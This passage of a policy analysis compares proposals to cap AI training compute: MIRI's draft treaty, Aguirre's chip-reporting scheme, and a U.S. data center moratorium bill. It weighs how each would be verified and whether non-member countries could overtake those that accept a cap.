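The draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations is low, which makes the agreement harder to enforce. At 40 percent utilization, about 325 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, while 10²⁶ would take about 32,500. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with around 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about sites with 1,000. If they are right, governments could find most clusters capable of breaking a 10²⁶ cap in 90 days, but many that could break the draft's limit might go undetected. A 10²⁶ cap would also need fewer members, because fewer countries have a suitable site.

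Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) makes a related proposal that would begin with the United States, China and any other countries that make advanced chips. The chips would report to an international agency how much computation they had done, and members would restrict exports of the best hardware to non-members. Starting with the chipmaking countries would avoid having to recruit every host country separately, but China would again have to agree.

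### Chip exports tied to equivalent laws

One proposal has reached Congress, although it would limit construction rather than training. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in March. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers in the United States until Congress passes laws on AI safety, workers and the effects of data centers, and expressly ends the moratorium. The definition covers sites that develop or run AI models "at scale", and sites above 20 MW with very dense server racks or liquid cooling.

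Section 4 of the bill would prohibit exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without laws comparable to those the bill demands of Congress. A country would need rules on matters such as government approval of AI products before release and protection against job losses, but it would not have to copy the moratorium. Few countries, if any, would qualify at first, so the ban would stop most exports of American AI hardware.

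Unlike agreements with individual host countries, this rule would treat Malaysia and Indonesia alike, and any country could regain its supply by changing its laws. But it would not cover chips already abroad unless someone transferred them, so a developer could still rent DayOne Nusajaya the day after the bill passed. The developer might not need to, because the bill would also let it train a model of any size at an existing American site.

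The bill is unlikely to pass. It was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in August (PolicySoup, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors (Broadband Breakfast, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Two House committees had yet to act on it at the end of August (LegiScan, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

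| | Carnegie coalition | MIRI draft | Moratorium bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | None | Ban above 10²⁴ operations; approval above 10²² | No limit on training; covers AI data centers "at scale" or above 20 MW with certain equipment |
| Members | Democracies, in a loose network | United States and China first, then as many states as possible | United States; other countries qualify through their own laws |
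| Verification | None for training runs; common standards on transparency and testing | Chip register, continuous monitoring and surprise inspections | Reports, subpoenas and inspections in the United States |
| Penalty for outsiders | Worse access to chips | No chips or equipment; sanctions and, in the last resort, force | No American hardware for AI data centers |
| Existing foreign clusters | No specific rule | Members declare them; outsiders' chips wear out, or members disable them | Not covered unless the hardware changes hands |

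### Would the outsiders take the lead?

The main objection to any partial cap is that it holds back the countries that obey it and leaves others free to overtake them. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, said of the moratorium bill, "I refuse to help hand the lead in AI to China", according to PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*. Phillips-Robins and colleagues make the same criticism.

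MIRI's researchers largely accept it as an argument against acting alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause by the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years before someone elsewhere caught up. These are rough guesses based on the gap between countries' best models at the time. They cover only how soon a rival could match today's American models, not how soon it could surpass them with far fewer chips.

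MIRI replies that an outsider couldn't go much further without supplies that only a few states control. The evidence for this is good for most countries. No country outside the supply chain could soon make its own frontier chips, and even China, after years of state investment, produces a tiny fraction of the American total. Chinese developers are also willing to pay large premiums for Nvidia chips abroad, which suggests that they can't easily replace them at home.

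The history of nuclear weapons is less encouraging. Most countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suppliers restricted exports of nuclear technology, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built weapons anyway. Supply controls probably kept the number of nuclear states down. A similar result would be good for a cap meant to slow AI development, but not for one meant to prevent every dangerous training run.

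Better training methods would also weaken the suppliers' control. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could get the results of a 10²⁶-operation run with about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which 1,200 H100s could perform in 90 days. Dozens of countries might have that many H100s. The MIRI Technical Governance Team has since suggested that the computation needed to catch up with existing models may be falling much faster, perhaps 60-fold a year. States that share a cap would therefore need a way to lower its threshold, and they would need more members each time they lowered it.

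A group of states that limited only training runs would have to accept that outsiders would slowly catch up with its limit. MIRI's draft deals with this by also restricting research, and it forbids members and their citizens to help with banned research anywhere.

For now, most other countries depend on the group's chips, but China has its own supply and some of the best developers. According to MIRI's November 2025 post, outsiders would find it virtually impossible to produce the most advanced AI hardware if the group included "China, the U.S., and their close allies". Without China, the group could still stop an American developer from using most foreign sites but could not stop Chinese companies from training above the limit.

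China might be willing to negotiate. A memo that MIRI updated in October 2026 collects statements since 2017 in which Chinese officials and prominent figures express interest in global AI governance. But expressing interest in governance does not commit China to limiting training runs, and a cap at the present American frontier would do little to constrain Chinese developers until they had enough chips to reach it.
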